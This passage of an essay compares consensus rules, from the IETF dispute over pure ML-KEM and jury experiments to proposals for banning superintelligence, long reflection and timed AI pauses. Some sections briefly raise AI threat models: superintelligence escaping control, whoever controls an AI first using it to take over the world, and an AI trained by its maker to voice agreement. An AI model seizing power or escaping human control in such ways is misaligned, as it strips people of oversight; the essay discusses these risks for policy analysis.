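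In a review for the IETF (2025), Wouters counted 23 people in favour, six against and one ambivalent, but he also went through the arguments, as Resnick recommends. He answered the warning about a future flaw by saying that nobody knew of one. He upheld the chairs' decision and attributed the objections largely to "personal opinions of risk and trust" that others did not share.

This is a fair description, but it shows where the method has trouble. Engineers can test whether a protocol congests a network, but they cannot test for a flaw that nobody has discovered, so they have to decide how much protection against it is worth. When people disagree about that, it is hard to say what would count as answering the objection.

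The group then considered three times whether to publish.

| Last call | Result |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | No consensus to publish the text as it stood |
| February 2026 | No decision to publish; the chairs later opened a third call |
| June and July 2026 | Rough consensus to publish |

After the November call, Joseph Salowey (2025), one of the chairs, reported that the largest group of participants wanted to publish the text unchanged. But many others wanted changes and a few opposed publication entirely, so the chairs sent the text back for revision. If they had only counted heads, the text might well have gone forward unchanged.

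In February, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked the chairs to treat his concerns as a blocking objection. Another participant answered that "Rough consensus is not veto-based", and Kobeissi (2026) cited Resnick's section on a hundred people for and five against. Both were partly right, because an objector has no right to stop a document but the others must answer the objection. Lee (2026), an opponent of publication, counted 22 people against it and 21 for it in that round, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*.

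When the chairs opened the third call, Salowey's *WG Last Call* (2026) listed what had changed. The group had marked the hybrid as recommended and banned the reuse of certain keys, and three other standards bodies had written in support of publication. Salowey asked people to say whether they supported publishing and not to discuss it further, because they had already gone over most arguments several times.

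That request was understandable, but it made the call look a lot like a vote. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Gutmann (2026) complained that the IETF votes, whatever it calls the procedure, and that both sides had tried to stack the result.

On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. That would fall short of Wicksell's three-quarters threshold. A European Commission official asked how the chairs had counted and weighed the responses, and Salowey replied that they would release no further analysis.

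Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the decision was defensible but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction without showing how they chose whom to include in it. The criticism is persuasive, because other people needed a way to check the fraction if it influenced the decision. If the arguments settled the matter, the chairs could have explained why each main objection had failed.

The objectors did change the document. One of them, Jacob Appelbaum, pointed out a risk in how ML-KEM uses random numbers, and the authors added a warning. Another, Muhammad Usama Sardar, found that the revisions resolved his technical concerns. A simple majority could have published the first version unchanged. The steering group then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August.

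The default also limited what either side could gain. Software already supported the pure version, so companies could use it even if the IETF published nothing, and publication does not force anyone to adopt it. But someone who visits a bank's website usually doesn't know which method protects the connection, and did not take part in choosing it.

### What experiments show about speaking and voting

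Quakers and engineers both rely on people with doubts to speak up. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker tested how a voting rule affects whether people speak up in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). They assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, each with between zero and five women. Each group discussed how to redistribute money its members would earn, and had to decide either by majority or unanimously.

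In most of the experiment's mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. But the gap disappeared when women were outnumbered and the group had to agree unanimously, probably because the majority could not finish without their agreement. Unanimity also helped outnumbered men, so women in the majority did better under majority rule. The experiment supports the claim that a veto helps a minority be heard, but it did not test whether a chair's duty to address objections would do the same.

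Requiring unanimity can also make people hide what they know. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer consider a jury that convicts only if every juror votes guilty. A juror's vote matters only when all the others vote guilty. The others have then probably seen strong evidence of guilt, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence may reason that they are right and vote guilty too.

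Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, and that each of six jurors privately sees a clue that points the right way 70% of the time. The jurors cannot talk to one another, and they consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The theory gives these results.

| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
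|---|---|---|---|
| Four | By their own clue | 7% | 26% |
| Six | By their own clue | 0.1% | 88% |
| Six | Strategically | 19% | 48% |

Unanimity protects the innocent very well if jurors vote according to their own clues. But if they vote strategically, those who see a clue of innocence vote guilty about 65% of the time, and unanimity produces more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than a majority of four.

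Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), using groups of three and six. Under unanimity, between a third and a half of those with a clue pointing to innocence voted guilty, which suggests that many people voted strategically. But people in the groups of six did so less often than the theory predicts, and overall, unanimity led to *fewer* wrongful convictions than majority rule.

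Discussion makes the voting rule less important. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let groups of nine exchange messages before voting. Most participants revealed their clues honestly, the groups made better decisions under every rule, and the differences between majority rule and unanimity shrank. This favours procedures that make people give reasons before they vote. However, an experimenter can check a group's decision against a known right answer, which isn't possible in a Quaker meeting.

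Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe propose a different solution in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018). Each person can vote yes, no or *veto*, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. Under ordinary unanimity, a "no" blocks the proposal whether it means "I have some doubts" or "this would harm me". With the separate veto, someone who has doubts can vote no without single-handedly blocking the proposal. If none of the six jurors used the veto, four yes votes would be enough, and the jurors would make only the errors in the table's first row.

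They prove that this rule is better for everyone than ordinary unanimity in a wide range of cases, and their laboratory experiments also favoured it. A Quaker who expresses doubts but stands aside makes the same distinction. But their rule keeps an absolute veto, so one person can still block a proposal to hold out for a better deal, or block every proposal on principle.

### Who decides that an objection has been answered?

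Quakers and engineers avoid this problem by not giving the objector the final decision. A single Polish deputy could end a parliament in return for a bribe, whereas an engineer who objects alone can only make the others explain themselves. Whoever judges whether the explanation is good enough then decides.

A clerk or chair can influence the result by deciding when people have talked enough and whose views deserve most weight. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Salz (2026) defended the right of the chairs in the TLS dispute to disregard messages from newcomers. Chairs may also restrict who can post. Opponents of the draft complained that moderators had restricted Bernstein's messages, and Salz replied that Bernstein refused to follow the mailing list's rules.

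Quakers check the clerk's judgement immediately, because everyone present hears the minute and can reject it. The British book of discipline also suggests that a clerk who is deeply involved in a matter should let somebody else take over. In the TLS group, one of the chairs wrote the disputed draft, but two others signed the announcements of the November and June calls.

An IETF participant who thinks a chair is wrong can appeal to an area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board. In *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026), Bernstein argues that these bodies are not independent. He alleges that defence contractors employ a majority of the board, and that the US National Security Agency has too much influence over the process. His definition of a defence contractor is very broad, since it includes Google, Nokia and the cable company Comcast. But his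 complaint raises a real difficulty, because an appeal will not reassure an objector who distrusts both the chair and the people hearing the appeal for the same reason.

The same difficulty once split the Quakers, because a method that relies on a trusted judge cannot easily settle a dispute over who the judge should be. In 1827 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting was divided between a more evangelical group and the followers of the preacher Elias Hicks. The two groups could not agree on a new clerk, so the existing one, whom Hicks's followers opposed, stayed in office by default. Many of Hicks's followers left and set up their own Yearly Meeting, and the two meetings did not reunite until 1955.

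### Could billions of people decide this way?

The number of people may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a group that counts arguments has to hear each one only once. If one person in a million had a new objection to some worldwide plan, 8.2 billion people would raise about 8,200. A panel that spent an hour on each would need roughly four years of full-time work, which is slow but much less time than the Quakers took to give up slaves.

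The lack of a shared purpose is harder to overcome. Engineers mostly agree that a protocol should work, so a chair can compare an objection with the group's technical requirements. Quakers believe that God's will exists and that they can find it together. But no common standard could show Bob that his demand to punish heretics has been addressed, and a judge who declared that it had been would be overruling him. The TLS dispute suggests that even experts with a common goal can lack a shared standard for judging objections when they disagree about how much risk to accept.

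Easy exit matters just as much, because it limits the harm of a bad decision. Hicks's followers could found another Yearly Meeting, and a company that distrusts pure ML-KEM can turn it off. Exit also restrains the people in charge, since a standards body loses its influence if engineers ignore its standards. People cannot escape a decision that changes the climate or the global balance of power, so whoever judged their objections would have more power over them than any Quaker clerk has, and less reason to listen.

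A worldwide body could preserve some possibility of exit by letting regions opt out of decisions whose effects stay local. For other decisions, it could require the judges to publish an answer to each serious objection and let people appeal to a panel that the judges did not choose. These safeguards would make objectors harder to ignore, but would not protect someone whose argument the judges understood and wrongly rejected. People might therefore still want an absolute veto over the few decisions that could take away their lives or freedom.

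## Who must agree before superintelligence or a long reflection

Two proposals would require wide agreement before humanity takes irreversible steps that could kill people or take away their freedom. One would prohibit *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms every person, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The other would postpone irreversible choices during a *long reflection*, a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what kind of future they want.

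### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They say it should not be lifted before there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable.

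The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed the Statement when the newsletter appeared, and the number later passed 70,000.

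Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an American poll released by the institute. In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show this, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

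Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. This fairly describes the condition about scientists, but the public could withhold its support even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe.

### Who would certify the conditions?

The Statement names nobody to decide when the world has met its conditions. A survey of researchers could test for scientific consensus, but the result would depend on how the surveyors combined the replies. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other 100 put it at 50%. Nine in ten think superintelligence is fairly safe, yet the average estimate is about 6%. A panel could weigh the arguments instead, as the internet engineers do, but it would face the difficulty they had with encryption, which is that nobody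 can test for an undiscovered flaw.

Public buy-in is no easier to certify. If two-thirds of the world's people had to agree, up to 2.7 billion could object and still lose, while requiring every country to agree would give even the smallest one a veto. Developers would also have a reason to influence the result. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who remembers colleagues saying that the company needed to sell the public on advanced AI or people would not let it build any.

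In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. But Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent, so the department would approve only less capable systems.

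The policy analyst Dean Ball objects to leaving open who would judge. According to thezvi, Ball argues that enforcing the Statement would require a global body with almost unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His reply justifies signing a statement of principle but does not address Ball's worry, because a single country can ban child labour within its borders, whereas a ban on superintelligence fails if one capable country ignores it.

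### What the long reflection would postpone

The philosopher Toby Ord describes the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level, then take its time over questions such as whether to redesign human nature or settle other star systems, while ordinary life went on. Ord compares the process to designing a constitution for humanity.

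His colleague William MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending "many centuries" on this before "locking in values or spreading across the stars", in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote. Ord sets no length. He requires only that people be confident enough about the broad direction before each step that might be irreversible, even if they haven't settled every moral question.

Neither philosopher proposes a voting rule. Ord hopes that people's views would converge or, failing that, that people could find the future that best reconciled the remaining views. This is closer to rough consensus than to unanimity. Starting the reflection would be harder, because everyone able to take an irreversible step would have to hold back. If one country sent out self-replicating spacecraft during the reflection, it would decide the future for everyone else.

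*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that building superintelligence first and reflecting afterwards with its help would not work by default. If the AI's values are fixed, its makers must settle the moral questions before they build it. If people can still change its values, whoever controls it first could use it to take over the world. Only impartial control of the AI would avoid both problems, and people would have to agree on that beforehand.

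Goldstein and Salib consider another shortcut, in which an AI does the equivalent of millions of years of thinking in an hour. They point out that people would then have to decide whether to obey the AI. If its conclusions were binding, the reflection would not rest on consent, but if they were only advice, people might reject them.

### The same vote with two results

Suppose the institute's poll had been a binding vote in which any decision needed three-quarters of the vote. A proposal to build superintelligence without waiting for scientific agreement would fail, because at most 36% could support it. A proposal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree would also fail, with 64% support. With both proposals rejected, the outcome would depend on whether building it was allowed by default.

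| Decision that needs agreement | Result without agreement | Who benefits from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | Nobody builds it | People who fear it or want more time |
| Stopping its development | Development continues | Developers, their investors and people who need its benefits soon |

The second of these defaults applies in late 2026. California and the European Union impose some safety duties on the largest developers, but no American or European law requires public consent before a company builds superintelligence. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

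Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain would reverse this default. To become law, an American bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, and Roll Call reports that Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Competition also makes it hard for anyone to stop alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world may need an "option to buy time" but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. A general pause therefore needs either the agreement of every developer able to continue or a government that can compel them. This unwritten unanimity rule protects the default, here continued development, as effectively as the Polish veto did.

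VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for limits within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. They add that such appeals over the previous eleven weeks had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement". David Sacks, a White House adviser, objects that the limits Anthropic wants would suit large companies, which can afford to comply, and keep out start-ups. He has a point, since a permit system can entrench whoever already holds a permit.

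American opinion is closer to slowing AI development than to either default. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

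### Keeping the option open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general argument for waiting. They considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. A society can preserve the wilderness now and still develop it later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after developing it. So preserving it has an extra value, now usually called *option value*, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

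Suppose superintelligence has a 70% chance of going well, which is worth 100, and a 30% chance of going badly, which is worth −200. Waiting ten years would reveal which outcome to expect, but reduce the value of the good outcome to 80.

| Choice | If it would go well | If it would go badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −200 | 10 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 80 | 0 | 56 |

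Building now is better than never building, but waiting is much better than either. The case for waiting depends on the chance of learning something in the meantime. If waiting had less than about an 18% chance of revealing the answer, building now would be better.

The case for waiting also depends on nobody else building superintelligence first. Suppose a careless rival might build it during the ten years, with an average value of −50. Waiting then beats building now only if the chance of this is below about 43%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds to the same danger differently. He would pause as soon as possible to show China that the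 United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Another argument for requiring agreement is that somebody will probably be too optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. If several people can each take an action alone, and each does so if they judge it worthwhile, whether it happens depends on the person with the highest estimate of its value. The more people there are, the more likely at least one of them is badly wrong, even if they all mean well.

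Suppose five laboratories each judge independently whether superintelligence would do more good than harm, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Who must be in favour | Chance of building it when it is harmful | Chance of not building it when it is beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of the five | 6% | 6% |
| Four of the five | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

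If any laboratory can act alone, at least one will build a harmful superintelligence two times out of three. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates this mistake, but the laboratories will then refuse to build a beneficial superintelligence just as often, because the most pessimistic laboratory decides. If harmful and beneficial outcomes are equally likely beforehand, requiring three votes is best when wrongly building is less than 4 times as bad as wrongly refusing, four votes when it is between 4 and 64 times as bad, and unanimity when it is more than 64 times as bad.

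A ratio of 64 may be modest for a step that could end humanity, particularly if the laboratories can vote again next year. But real laboratories do not judge independently. They read the same research and have similar financial reasons to be hopeful, so five votes in favour would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. This is a reason to include people outside the industry, as the Statement does.

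### The costs of waiting

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the long reflection in a 2021 blog post. He argued that irreversible change is common, because many small choices add up over a few decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would therefore take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

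Hanson's last point is a strong objection to requiring unanimity at the end of a reflection, because a rule adopted to avoid locking in a choice would lock in the delay instead.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a long reflection would have to block even modest growth. At 3% a year, the world economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, and they argue that people could not spend two centuries preparing for such a change without first preventing it. They consider the alternative that free societies are already reflecting, through elections and markets, but then it is unclear what new process the proposal would add.

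The argument works against a reflection that postpones every large change, but it is weaker against Ord's version, which could allow growth on Earth while delaying a few steps such as settling space. But someone would have to decide which kinds of growth were safe, and a mistake would hurt the poor. A person who earns $2,000 a year would earn about $8,800 after fifty years of 3% growth. Holding that income at $2,000 makes nobody worse off than today, but it leaves this person far worse off than they would be without the reflection. Halting growth would also preserve existing fortunes.

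For some people, a delay is irreversible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest calculation, people now alive would live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if they get it and all goes well, because he assumes that everyone would then stay as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these figures, superintelligence would raise average life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone.

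A delay could still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk enough. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give everybody the same very long life. The table shows how much a year's delay must reduce that risk to be worthwhile for people of different ages.

| Person | Rough chance of dying within the year | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
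| World average | 0.75% | 0.6 percentage points |
| Aged 80 | 5% | 4 percentage points |

If a year of safety research would cut the risk by one percentage point, the 20-year-old should want the delay and the 80-year-old should not. Under a unanimity rule, the one who preferred the default would get their way. Bostrom concludes that, on many assumptions, it would be best to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

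Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out people who are not yet born. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and reached almost the opposite result, that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

### Testing both defaults for bias

People often prefer an existing arrangement just because it exists. Bostrom and Ord proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something needs to explain why the present amount happens to be best. Some explanations are acceptable, for example that any change is risky or expensive.

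Applying the test to the default that development continues means asking people who oppose slowing AI down whether they would like to speed it up. Trump, who wants the United States to win the AI race, can consistently answer yes. The 27% of Americans who think the pace is about right would need to explain why, because the pace results from competition between companies and nobody chose it as the best.

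For the default of no superintelligence, the question is different. If a natural disaster were about to hold AI at its present level for a century, would supporters of a hundred-year reflection pay to prevent it? If so, they cannot think that a century without progress is good in itself. They could reply that people can end a reflection once they are ready, but cannot end the disaster. This reply works only if people could actually end the reflection, and requiring unanimity to end it would make that unlikely.

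The test could also apply to the past. If someone in 1800 had proposed two centuries of reflection before industrialisation, most people alive today would probably be glad that nobody had agreed. But the steam engine could not have killed everyone, so supporters of delay have a reason to treat superintelligence differently.

### Pauses that end and pauses that grow

As with the EU's sanctions, an expiry date can make an agreement easier to accept. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. They opened negotiations on permanent agreements after five years and brought those into force four years later. Forethought also suggests that a law might expire after a certain amount of computing instead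 of a number of years, since AI could greatly increase how much changes in twenty years.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies this to AI. The leading country might pause for one month as AI began to improve rapidly, and use the month to decide whether it needed another. Similarly, delegates from every country might spend a month writing a constitution that lasted only a year. A month is much easier to agree on than a century, and people would choose each extension knowing more than they know now.

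The same process could go wrong. The essay describes rulers who secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and then another forty, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whoever runs a pause could do this too, so the rule for extending the pause matters more than its initial length.

| Rule for the pause | Result if governments disagree |
|---|---|
| It ends unless all of them renew it | Development resumes, even if only one wants this |
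| It continues until all of them end it | The pause continues, even if only one wants this |
| A majority decides at each date | The larger side gets its way until the next date |

The third rule keeps any one government from controlling the default, although a powerful country in the minority might ignore the result. A group could also require a larger majority each time it extends a pause, so that a short pause is easy to get and a very long one needs strong support.

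AI companies have proposed some pauses that end by default and others that continue by default. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei wants a law under which a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Development then continues unless somebody intervenes. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to stop at each threshold until they demonstrated adequate safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That would be true if OpenAI judged its own safeguards, but much less so if an independent body did.

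### Different thresholds and guarantees

The example of the five laboratories suggests requiring more agreement for steps that are harder to undo. A regulator could approve a narrow tool for designing drugs, because it could withdraw the approval later. A large majority might have to approve a powerful new model that stays on its developer's computers. It would make sense to require near-unanimity before publishing a dangerous model's files, since nobody could recall the copies. Hanson's objection applies here too, because a hundred individually reversible steps may together produce a world that nobody can change back.

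ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty in a September 2026 essay. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easiest, followed by shared testing of models before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder. Governments could start with the easy agreements, but these do the least to stop one country from taking an irreversible step alone.

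Guarantees could win over some of the people who would otherwise lose. Forethought suggests that China might let the United States go first if the Americans credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. China would need a way to check and enforce that promise, which is difficult when the other side has a superintelligence. People who would suffer from a delay could get an exemption for medical AI. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs. No guarantee would satisfy someone like Bob, who objects to superintelligence whatever it offers.

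### People nobody can ask

All these procedures leave out people who do not exist yet. If superintelligence destroys humanity, future generations will never be born and so could not object. If a long reflection delays superintelligence, people born in the meantime will live with a choice they had no part in. A group could appoint guardians to vote for future people. But the guardians would be people alive today, who disagree about superintelligence as much as everyone else does, and a veto would give their opinions far more weight than other people's.

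If AI systems ever have interests of their own, they raise a harder problem because someone could make them in large numbers. Goldstein and Salib warn that if each AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could win elections. They suggest excluding AIs that only do what a particular person wants, or limiting AIs to a fixed share of the total vote. A limited share would work under majority rule but not under unanimity, where a single AI could block a decision. An AI's agreement would also prove little, because its maker could have trained it to agree.
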